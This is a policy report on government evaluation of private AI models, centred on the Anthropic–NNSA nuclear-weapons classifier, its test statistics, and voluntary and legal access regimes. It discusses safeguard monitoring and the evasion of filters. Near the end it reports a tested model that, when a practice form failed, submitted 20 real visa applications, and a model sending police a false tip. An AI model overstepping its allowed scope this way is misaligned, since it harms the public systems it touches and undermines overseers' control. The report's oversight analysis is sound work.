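# Government testing of private AI systems as a model for making technology safer: precedents, design and limits

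## What the arrangement is and who takes part

In government testing of private AI systems, a company lets public officials examine an AI model, often before customers can use it. The officials test whether the model could help someone build a weapon, break into computer networks or do other serious harm. Companies and governments have done this since 2024, mainly in the United States and the United Kingdom, where companies provide their models under voluntary agreements. In at least one case, officials also helped a company build a defence against the danger they were testing for.

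The partners in that case are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that they had together developed a filter that picks out conversations about making nuclear weapons and lets through those about nuclear energy or medicine. Anthropic promised to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies developing the most advanced AI, and said it hoped the partnership "can serve as a blueprint".

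### Three readings of the claim

Anthropic itself gave the narrowest reading, that "any AI developer" could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. Even this would require the NNSA to have the staff and the will to repeat the work with several companies, and each company to want a filter that it is not required to have. Anthropic offered its materials to companies that "choose" to use them, so companies can also decline them.

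The same announcement makes a larger claim, that the model of partnership "can be replicated in other national security domains". On this reading, the method to be replicated is that officials with secret knowledge probe a model, reduce what they know to something they are allowed to share, and leave the company's engineers to turn it into a working defence. This method probably suits nuclear weapons unusually well, because governments hold so much of the sensitive knowledge. In biology, much of the worrying knowledge is in published papers, and many of the best experts work at universities. In hacking, private security firms know a lot that governments also know. A public agency may still have something to add in those fields, such as intelligence about who is trying to do what, but a company can also get help elsewhere.

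The broadest reading treats the partnership as a model for making technology in general safer. On this reading, a private product, whether a chatbot, a reactor or a telephone network, becomes safer when a public body can look inside it on agreed terms. Anthropic did not claim this outright, but it wrote that the project "shows the power of public-private partnerships". A few years of AI testing cannot settle a claim that broad. Nuclear power, banking, telecoms, chemicals and aviation have much longer records of outsiders checking private companies' work, including some failures.

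It helps to distinguish testing from building under all three readings. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude before anyone began work on the filter. Government evaluators mostly test, and testing makes a system safer only when someone acts on the results.

### Why each side needs the other

Companies hold the models and employ the engineers who understand them. Without a developer's cooperation, officials could test only the released product, with its protections switched on, and customers would already have access to any dangerous abilities it had.

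Governments hold classified knowledge of weapons and threats, so a company that tests its own model by asking for help with a bomb design may not be able to tell whether the answer is any good. The people who can tell work under secrecy rules and may not be free to explain what is wrong with it. Anthropic gave this as its reason for going to the NNSA. The agency had to protect classified information and the company had to protect its users' data, and Anthropic described reconciling these requirements as harder than the engineering.

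Governments also have a duty to the public. A company answers to its owners and customers, but most victims of a nuclear or biological attack would be neither. Officials also use the US testing agreements to stay informed about the state of international AI competition, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. In the Congressional Research Service's July 2026 briefing for Congress, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, analysts expected that companies joining the newest federal scheme may get closer security collaboration but may also face more probing questions about their models' architecture and training data.

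### Basic terms

A government evaluator is a public body, or staff working for it, that tests a company's AI model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, such as enriching uranium for a bomb. A classifier is an automatic system that sorts text into categories, in this case harmful and harmless conversations. Anthropic compares its nuclear classifier to an email spam filter.

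Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary would. For instance, a tester might pose as a student and try to get weapons information from a model through a series of harmless-looking questions. A pre-deployment evaluation is any testing of a model before its developer releases it, such as when an official measures, two weeks before launch, how well a model finds flaws in banking software.

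Privileged access is access that customers don't get, such as to an unreleased model, a version without safeguards, or internal documents. NIST reports that developers frequently give US evaluators models with reduced or removed safeguards. They do this because a tester who gets a refusal learns that the safeguard worked that time, but little about what the model could do for someone who got past it.

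### The public bodies

The main US evaluator is a small center inside NIST, part of the Commerce Department. It has had three names in three years, the second of which was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, naming cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It also assesses foreign models and represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. It is odd for a safety tester to look for faults in companies' products and also defend those companies against foreign rules.

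By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Its position has since become less secure. An Associated Press report of November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described a center that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Later that month, however, the center asked for public comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

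CAISI also chairs the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which brings in expertise that the center lacks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part. They develop test methods and run joint red-teaming exercises on nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber dangers, among others.

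The NNSA has the narrowest role of the American bodies. Its expertise is in nuclear weapons, and in the Anthropic project it red teamed the models, supplied a list of warning signs that it could lawfully share, and checked the filter's results.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, has the newest role and in some respects the strongest. President Trump gave it that role in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the NSA's director consults other officials and then decides whether a model's hacking ability passes a classified threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model". The order creates no licensing requirement, and developers may choose whether to join the program and give the government early access, but they cannot opt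 out of the NSA's assessment (Breaking Defense, 2026). On paper, CAISI leads the unclassified testing and the NSA makes the classified judgement about hacking. The division is less clear in practice because CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of the government's science department and not a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations and count similar organisations in ten other countries. Its weak point, they note, is that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on the goodwill of the developers it examines.

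The EU AI Office sits inside the European Commission and enforces the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, against providers of the most advanced models. According to the Commission, the office can request information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market. The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use the formal powers only if those fail. The office has already used the mildest of these powers, the request for information. It sent its first formal requests three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November 2026 the Commission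 was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent safety incidents.

### From Bletchley to "super intelligence"

These bodies are young, and governments keep renaming them:

- November 2023: Britain hosts an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and sets up its AI Safety Institute. The US vice president announces an American counterpart, an event that NIST (2024) lists among its milestones for the year.
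- April 2024: Anthropic and the NNSA begin assessing Claude models for nuclear risks.
- November 2024: the US institute forms the TRAINS Taskforce, just before the first meeting of an international network of such institutes in San Francisco.
- February 2025: the British institute swaps "Safety" for "Security" in its name.
- June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turns the US institute into CAISI. The title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls the new center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science".
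- August 2025: Anthropic publishes its blueprint claim.
- May 2026: CAISI announces new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- August 2026: the EU AI Office's enforcement powers take effect.
- September 2026: Trump signs an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).
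- October 2026: CAISI appears under its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as co-author of NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). (CISA is the US civilian cybersecurity agency.)

Finally, the vocabulary has changed. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Trump told all departments to write "superintelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI", so "SI systems" in a recent US document are ordinary AI systems. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The move from "safety" to "security" and "standards" reflects policy more than the SI renaming does. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift in federal attention from AI safety, such as aligning models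 with human values, towards security concerns such as cyberattacks.

### What a workable blueprint has to deliver

An arrangement of this kind can fail in several separate ways, and doing well on one count doesn't make up for failing on another. Some of the requirements also pull against each other. Secrecy protects weapons knowledge but makes it hard for outsiders to judge the evaluators, and tough consequences may scare off companies that are free to stay away. Copying one nuclear filter takes less than making a whole technology safer, so a shortfall that hardly matters for the filter could be fatal to the broader claims. There are six tests:

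1. Enough access. Evaluators need the versions of a model, and the documents, that would reveal a danger, and they need them early enough to matter. In Britain the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the country's approach.

2. Competent and independent evaluators. They must understand the danger, and neither the company nor politicians should be able to bend what they find. Having a strong regulator does not guarantee this. Uuk describes an open letter whose signatories complain that the EU's most demanding rules still rest on what providers declare about themselves, and who want the EU to build the capacity to check.

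3. Consequences for bad findings. If a test turns up something alarming, somebody has to fix the model, delay it or stop it. The Commons committee counts the missing "power to stop" as another of its gaps.

4. Protection of secrets. Weapons information must not leak to companies' staff or users, and trade secrets and unreleased models must not leak from governments. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could itself attract attackers.

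5. Public accountability. People outside the arrangement need some way to tell whether it works. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* raises this problem with the NSA's role, where the yardstick is classified and the agency's director has the final say.

6. Coverage of the developers that matter. A voluntary scheme has a hole in it wherever a major developer declines to join, and the early US agreements covered only Anthropic and OpenAI. Even if every leading American company signed up, there would still be open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. A dangerous skill that one company carefully locks away may therefore turn up within the year in a model whose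 safeguards users can strip out.

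## A complete example: building a filter for nuclear weapons questions

Most of the public information about the nuclear filter comes from Anthropic, which built it and published its test results. But the company released enough figures for outsiders to estimate how strong the evidence is.

### A year of testing in a top secret environment

The NNSA tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Its experts looked for ways someone could misuse the models, for example to develop a weapon. They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its day) in one before. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business to prepare Claude for government use.

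The classified setting mattered because a weapons expert's questions can be as sensitive as the answers. A precise question about a bomb design reveals which part of the design is hard, and an ordinary chat service would keep that question in a company's logs. On a classified system, the testers could ask such questions freely and check the answers against everything they knew.

OpenAI tested its o1 model without that help and concluded in the system card (a published safety summary) that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. But its testers had used no classified information, which limited their ability to assess certain steps in making a weapon. OpenAI added that a comprehensive evaluation would require collaboration with the Energy Department.

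At least for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the NNSA's testing came after deployment. Anthropic unveiled the model in June 2024, and the agency was still due to test it in a pilot program running until February 2025. Anthropic withheld the findings from the public because of their sensitivity, though it told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Claude ever gave the NNSA's experts an answer that worried them. The later decision to build a filter is only weak evidence that it did, since a company might build one as a precaution against future models.

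### From secret knowledge to a list of warning signs

After the testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic its list of warning signs, which neither side has published. An invented example might be a user's interest in enriching uranium far beyond what a power reactor needs.

The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to read it. This was possible because a warning sign can reveal much less than the knowledge behind it. An engineer can train a program to detect a type of question without learning the answer, just as a customs officer can work from a list of suspicious machine parts without knowing how to assemble them.

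The NNSA has to leave a warning sign off the list if it would give away a secret, so the filter may be weakest on questions about the secrets the government most wants to protect. The agency could check for such gaps by trying the finished filter on classified questions inside its own secure environment, but Anthropic doesn't describe such a test.

### How made-up prompts let each side keep its secrets

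Anthropic's engineers turned the list into a classifier that could pick out worrying nuclear questions in real time. They then had to find out whether it worked without drawing on either classified material or users' conversations. The two sides settled on synthetic prompts, meaning questions that they made up for the test. The work went in a loop:

1. The NNSA supplied some example prompts.
2. Anthropic used these to generate hundreds more, some harmful and some benign, each with the label that a perfect classifier would give it.
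3. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores agreed with the expected labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier in response to the agency's comments and went round again.

Staff on both sides could read every prompt, because no prompt came from a real user or a secret file. The NNSA's experts used classified knowledge to judge the results, but they only had to pass back a verdict and some feedback. The company learns a little from each correction about where the government draws the line, but this discloses much less than explaining why the line is there.

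The method also has a weakness common in machine learning. If engineers keep adjusting a classifier until it does well on a set of prompts, its score on those prompts will overstate how well it handles new ones. The usual remedy is to hold back some prompts for a final test. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. Those may have been separate batches, but Anthropic did not say so when it announced the results.

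### What the test figures prove

According to the announcement, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms on benign prompts, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300.

Anthropic didn't say how many of the prompts were harmful, but the number can be calculated from the three figures. Since there were no false alarms, every wrong label was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. It missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, which was 3.8% of the whole set. The harmful share was therefore 3.8 divided by 5.2, or about 73%. In a set of 300, about 219 prompts were harmful and only about 80 were benign. The classifier missed 11 or 12 of the harmful ones.

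Eighty benign prompts is a small sample for estimating a false-alarm rate. If the classifier's true rate is r, the chance of no false alarms in 80 prompts is (1 − r)^80. At a rate of 1%, that chance is about 45%, so a classifier that wrongly flags one benign conversation in a hundred could easily have flagged none of the 80. The chance drops to 5% when r reaches about 3.7%. By the usual 95% standard, then, the test rules out false-alarm rates above 3.7% but not lower ones. To show that the rate was under 0.01%, Anthropic would have needed to test about 30,000 benign prompts without a false alarm.

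The detection rate is more certain because the harmful prompts were more numerous. The same standard gives a range of roughly 91% to 97%. But both calculations treat the prompts as a fair sample of what people write to Claude, when they were not drawn from real conversations.

The 96% accuracy figure, which both news reports gave, is the least useful of the three because it depends heavily on the mix of prompts. A program that labelled everything harmful would have scored 73% on this test. In real traffic, where harmful conversations are presumably very rare, a program that never flagged anything would be right almost every time but would miss every harmful conversation.

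### Why rare events make false alarms matter

When a filter searches for something rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than correct flags. Anthropic calls nuclear conversations rare but has not published how many are harmful, so the numbers here are illustrative assumptions. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is harmful and the classifier reads ten million conversations. At the tested detection rate, it would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful ones. The share of its flags that are correct would then depend on how many harmless conversations it also flags.

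| Assumed false-alarm rate | False flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% of all benign conversations | about 370,000 | about 95 | 0.03%, or 1 in 3,900 |
| 0.01% of all benign conversations | about 1,000 | about 95 | 9%, or 1 in 12 |
| 3.7%, but only of benign conversations on nuclear subjects | about 370 | about 95 | 21%, or 1 in 5 |

The first row is almost certainly too pessimistic. It assumes that the classifier is as likely to wrongly flag a request for a soup recipe as a question about reactor fuel. The benign test prompts were probably about nuclear subjects, since those are what the filter has to tell apart from weapons questions. If so, the 3.7% bound applies only to conversations about those subjects. The third row makes this correction, and also assumes that one conversation in 1,000 touches on a nuclear subject and that the classifier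 never flags conversations about anything else. The true false-alarm rate could also be far below 3.7%, but the test was too small to show it.

Whether one correct flag in five, or one in twelve, is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. If a person or a second program reviews each flagged conversation, a few hundred false flags are manageable. If the company instead cut off every flagged user, most of them would be students, engineers and people worried by the news.

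### What happened with real conversations

Anthropic deployed the classifier as an experimental addition to its other safeguards, monitoring an unspecified share of Claude's traffic. The chance of flagging a harmful conversation depends as much on that share as on the detection rate. If the company monitored 10% of conversations, for example, a single harmful one would have only about a 9.5% chance of being flagged. Over 20 harmful conversations, the chance of at least one flag would rise to about 86%. That second figure is optimistic because it treats the conversations as independent, while a user whose way of asking gets past the classifier once will probably get past it again.

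Monitoring is also weaker than blocking, because the user may already have the answer by the time a reviewer reads the flagged conversation. The company can still close the account and learn from the attempt.

The classifier had raised no false alarms in the test, but it soon raised some afterwards. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations in which people were only discussing those events. Anthropic caught these errors with a second step it calls hierarchical summarization, in which a program reviews many flagged conversations together, which made it possible to recognise that these were about current affairs.

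The episode shows that a single false-alarm rate can mislead, because false alarms may come in bursts when news prompts thousands of people to ask about a subject the test prompts did not cover. Anthropic conceded that real conversations often fall into grey areas that are hard to capture with synthetic prompts, but still judged that the classifier performed well. It did not report how many live conversations the classifier flagged or how many of those flags were correct, so an outsider cannot tell which row of the table is closest to the truth.

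Reviewing flags together reduces false alarms, but it can't catch harmful conversations that the classifier never flagged. Anthropic has to rely on its other safeguards for those. By May 2025, Anthropic had described real-time classifiers trained to block dangerous uses, and more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards). It also let some users work with models whose output those classifiers did not restrict.

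Anthropic's best evidence that the new filter catches real attempts came by accident. Some of its own red teamers were running routine tests with deliberately worrying prompts, unaware that the filter was on, and it flagged their prompts. In one respect this was a fairer test than the synthetic set, because the testers could not have shaped their prompts to suit the filter. But they wanted their prompts to look bad, whereas a careful spy would try to make them look harmless. Anthropic also did not say how many prompts the testers tried or whether any got through.

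### Whether a chatbot is the right place to stand guard

A filter on nuclear knowledge makes the public safer only if a lack of knowledge helps stop attackers from getting a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Anthropic chose to spread its method, has cast some doubt on that. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, which draws on a series of workshops the Forum held in 2025 with a disarmament research centre in Vienna, concludes that the main obstacle for a malicious actor is getting high-quality nuclear material, and that hazardous knowledge matters less. A chatbot cannot supply this material. The most tightly controlled category starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium, or 5 kilograms of the isotope U-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20%.

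In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute, according to Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?*. If a student could do this with public sources, a chatbot that draws on public text may add little. But officials evidently thought that a design assembled from public facts was worth suppressing, and a model that can assemble one for anyone who asks poses the same problem on a larger scale. A paper design is also a long way from a working bomb, so expert help may matter at many later steps.

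The experts at the Forum's workshops were more worried about theft of nuclear material and sabotage of nuclear facilities. They thought AI might help an attacker piece together a plant's layout and weak points from scattered public documents, plan a way through its defences, or write convincing fake messages to its staff. An attacker could do all of this without asking how a weapon works, so a filter built from signs of weapons development may well miss it. These activities also look much like preparations for an attack on any other guarded site.

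Another criticism, made in *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), is that giving AI models sensitive nuclear data creates a new risk of proliferation, because states or groups that don't know how to build a weapon might learn from the models. The paper discusses companies that want language models to draft licence applications for reactors. Westinghouse, a large nuclear company, has trained a model for this on its own proprietary data. If the paper is right, some of the most dangerous models may end up being specialised ones inside the nuclear industry, where Anthropic's filter does not run. The paper also points out that attackers can get around a commercial model's safety filters, which would apply to Anthropic's filter too.

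Guerra and Khlaaf also stress how often language models get facts wrong. In one test they cite, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude each answered fewer than half of a set of short factual questions correctly. A model that unreliable would be a poor guide to building a bomb. But the models tested were from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since, so unreliability is not much of a safeguard.

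The filter probably matters least against a lone amateur, who couldn't get the fissile material whatever a chatbot told him. It is more useful against a government or well-funded group that has the material, or expects to get it, but lacks enough experienced designers. Yet such a group could also download a model and run it on its own computers, where Anthropic's filters wouldn't apply. The benefit is therefore real but fairly narrow, though it grows if the best closed models stay well ahead of the downloadable ones. It may still be enough to justify the filter, which is a small burden compared with the harm it guards against.

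### Whether anyone else has taken it up

An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The Frontier Model Forum's members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but there is little public sign that any of them has implemented it. The Forum's research update mentions classifiers that flag keywords only as one possible safeguard, and it names no company that has adopted the NNSA filter. Neither does the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page, whose only news item is Axios' article on Anthropic's announcement.

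A company might be using the filter without saying so. The Forum publishes material from this workstream only after experts have reviewed it, because it fears drawing attention to dangerous ideas. Its public research, however, has focused on the security of plants and materials. The workshops deliberately set weapons development aside because progress there would have required classified information. The Forum also wants to design tests that need no secret information. Anthropic's method instead depends on finding a way to work with people who hold the secrets.

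Other developers that wanted to build a similar filter would not have to start from nothing. The NNSA leads parts of the US government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. NNSA (2025) announced in August that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on a classified network on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, to speed up national security research. The agency was using the models, not helping OpenAI build a filter, but the project shows that it can host a second developer's systems in a secure setting. The main difficulty may be persuading a company to spend engineers' time on a danger that its own industry body ranks below theft and sabotage.

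The Forum thinks knowledge that is harmful by itself is easier to identify for biological and chemical weapons than for nuclear ones, so a filter on knowledge could do more good against those weapons. But officials probably have fewer secrets to contribute to building one.

The original partnership ran into trouble in early 2026, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology during a dispute between the company and the Pentagon. He gave them six months to phase it out. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic technology. Anthropic runs the filter, which can keep working without the agency. But NNSA staff cannot red team a new version of Claude without using it, and only people with their knowledge can tell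 when the list of warning signs needs to change.

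## Setting the terms: voluntary agreement or legal duty

The NNSA could test Claude only because Anthropic let it, and a dispute in Washington put the partnership in doubt within two years. Anyone setting up a similar arrangement has to decide whether the evaluator's access will be based on an agreement between an agency and one company, a public promise by companies, or a law. The choice largely determines who can end the access, what a company loses by refusing, and what records a court or legislature could demand afterwards.

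### Agreements with one company at a time

CAISI relies on agreements with AI developers. In August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it announced memoranda of understanding that would give it access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's major new models before and after release. They also covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, NIST reported.

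The broad purposes are public. The agreements allow testing before release, further assessment after it, and joint research. But NIST announced the agreements without their texts, which leaves outsiders guessing about the terms that would matter most in a dispute:

- which models a company has to hand over, and how long before release
- whether it must supply a version without safeguards when CAISI asks for one
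- whether CAISI can publish a finding that the company dislikes
- what happens if a test turns up a serious danger
- how much notice either side has to give before leaving

NIST says developers "frequently" supply models with weaker safeguards. The word "frequently" suggests that developers decide case by case, though it may only mean that some tests don't need such models.

A memorandum of understanding usually records what two parties intend to do. Courts seldom enforce one unless its wording shows that both sides meant to be bound. So if a company stopped sending models, CAISI would probably have no legal remedy. The company would lose the evaluators' advice, some goodwill in Washington and perhaps government business, but it would not be fined.

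A third party can also interrupt this kind of access. Before October 2026, the Trump administration asked American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, then reversed itself, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The institute had no law to invoke. A legal duty in Britain might not have secured access, since the companies and their models are American, but it would have given the companies a reason to refuse Washington's request.

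Congress has more power than the public to find out what the agreements contain. A committee can ask the Commerce Department for the texts and the test results, and can issue a subpoena if the department refuses. Anyone else can file a request under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts classified material and confidential business information, and those exemptions probably cover most of the important content. A court would normally see the documents only if somebody sued.

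### A promise made in public

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of control that each company agreed to put in place:

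1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The company also has to make sure that its models don't hack into or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company has fixed any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
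4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that problems get fixed.

None of these layers gives a government evaluator access to anything, including unreleased models. Each company finds its own outside auditor, which could be CAISI or a commercial firm, and the auditor reports to the company's board. The accord might still make models safer if the auditors are good and the boards listen to them.

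The accord sets no penalties and no timetable (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated the draft, which Huang and administration officials helped shape. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign. A signatory could stop complying without telling anyone, and the public might not find out, because the companies did not promise to publish their audits.

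Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start. Trump's adviser David Sacks, however, treated it as sufficient (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text allows for either view, since the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

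A public promise can still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it might argue that a company did so by advertising these controls and never building them. Someone harmed by a model could also sue, cite the accord as evidence of what a careful developer does, and ask the court to order the company to produce its audit reports. Both routes are speculative and would be used only after something had gone wrong.

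### The October demand to report incidents

Ten days after the signing, the White House tried something that sounded much more like a legal duty. On 8 October Anthropic had told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load and the model found and used the real one, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of the applications. Police in Philadelphia also said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder.

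The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI launched that month, responded on 9 October that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and must repair any harm. They added that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement.

The task force's leaders appealed to national security, the government's responsibility to protect its own systems, and a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading companies, presumably the accord, but they cited no statute or regulation. The four layers do not include reporting incidents to the government, and Mascellino notes that the accord created no new regulatory requirements. Executive Order 14409 provides no legal basis either, because it disclaims mandatory licensing and relies on voluntary cooperation.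 Other federal rules on cyber incidents mostly require the attacked organisation to report, whereas here the developer's own model carried out the intrusion.

Government lawyers may have had a legal basis in mind that the task force left out, but what officials did next makes that less likely. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to build a reporting system. The next day NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents. In mid-November Michael was still describing progress towards national standards for reporting, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (The Express Tribune, 2026). The task force's 120 days began when it adopted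 its charter at the October meeting, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), so they run until 12 February 2027.

The statement is therefore best understood as a political demand. A company would still think hard before defying it, because the federal government buys a lot of AI, the chair of the FTC is one of the task force's four leaders, and Trump told agencies earlier in the year to stop using Anthropic's products. But this pressure varies with the president's opinion of the company, and the government can't apply it to an incident that the company has kept secret.

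The administration's other answer is to hold companies liable for the harm their models do. Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. Legal experts interviewed for *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) said that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may not be strong enough for this. Courts have few precedents for dividing the blame between the company that made a model and the customer who told it what to do.

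### Powers written into law

The European Union has the legal power to demand access. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the EU AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task. The office can do this to judge whether the provider is obeying the law, if the information it has already collected is insufficient. It can also do it to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can then request access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing. The request has to state the legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fine.

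Article 101 caps fines at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the cap would be €1.5 billion. A provider that refuses access, deliberately or through negligence, can be fined even if nothing is wrong with its model. It can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. EU lawmakers would have to amend the Act to take these powers away.

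Under the Act, a request for information generally comes before an evaluation. The office began sending these requests in August 2026. It may find Article 92 hard to use on unreleased models, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Some duties start earlier, such as notifying the Commission once a developer knows that a model will cross the Act's threshold for training computation. But a developer could probably resist a demand to hand over an unfinished model, whereas CAISI receives unreleased models by agreement.

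California and New York have also imposed duties on developers, but neither requires them to let officials test a model. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report when they release a new model. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

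New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect in January 2027.

Both laws are aimed at catastrophes. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a reportable incident if someone dies or is injured, so the visa applications would probably not have qualified. Even if they had, the public might not have seen the report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The state will, however, publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

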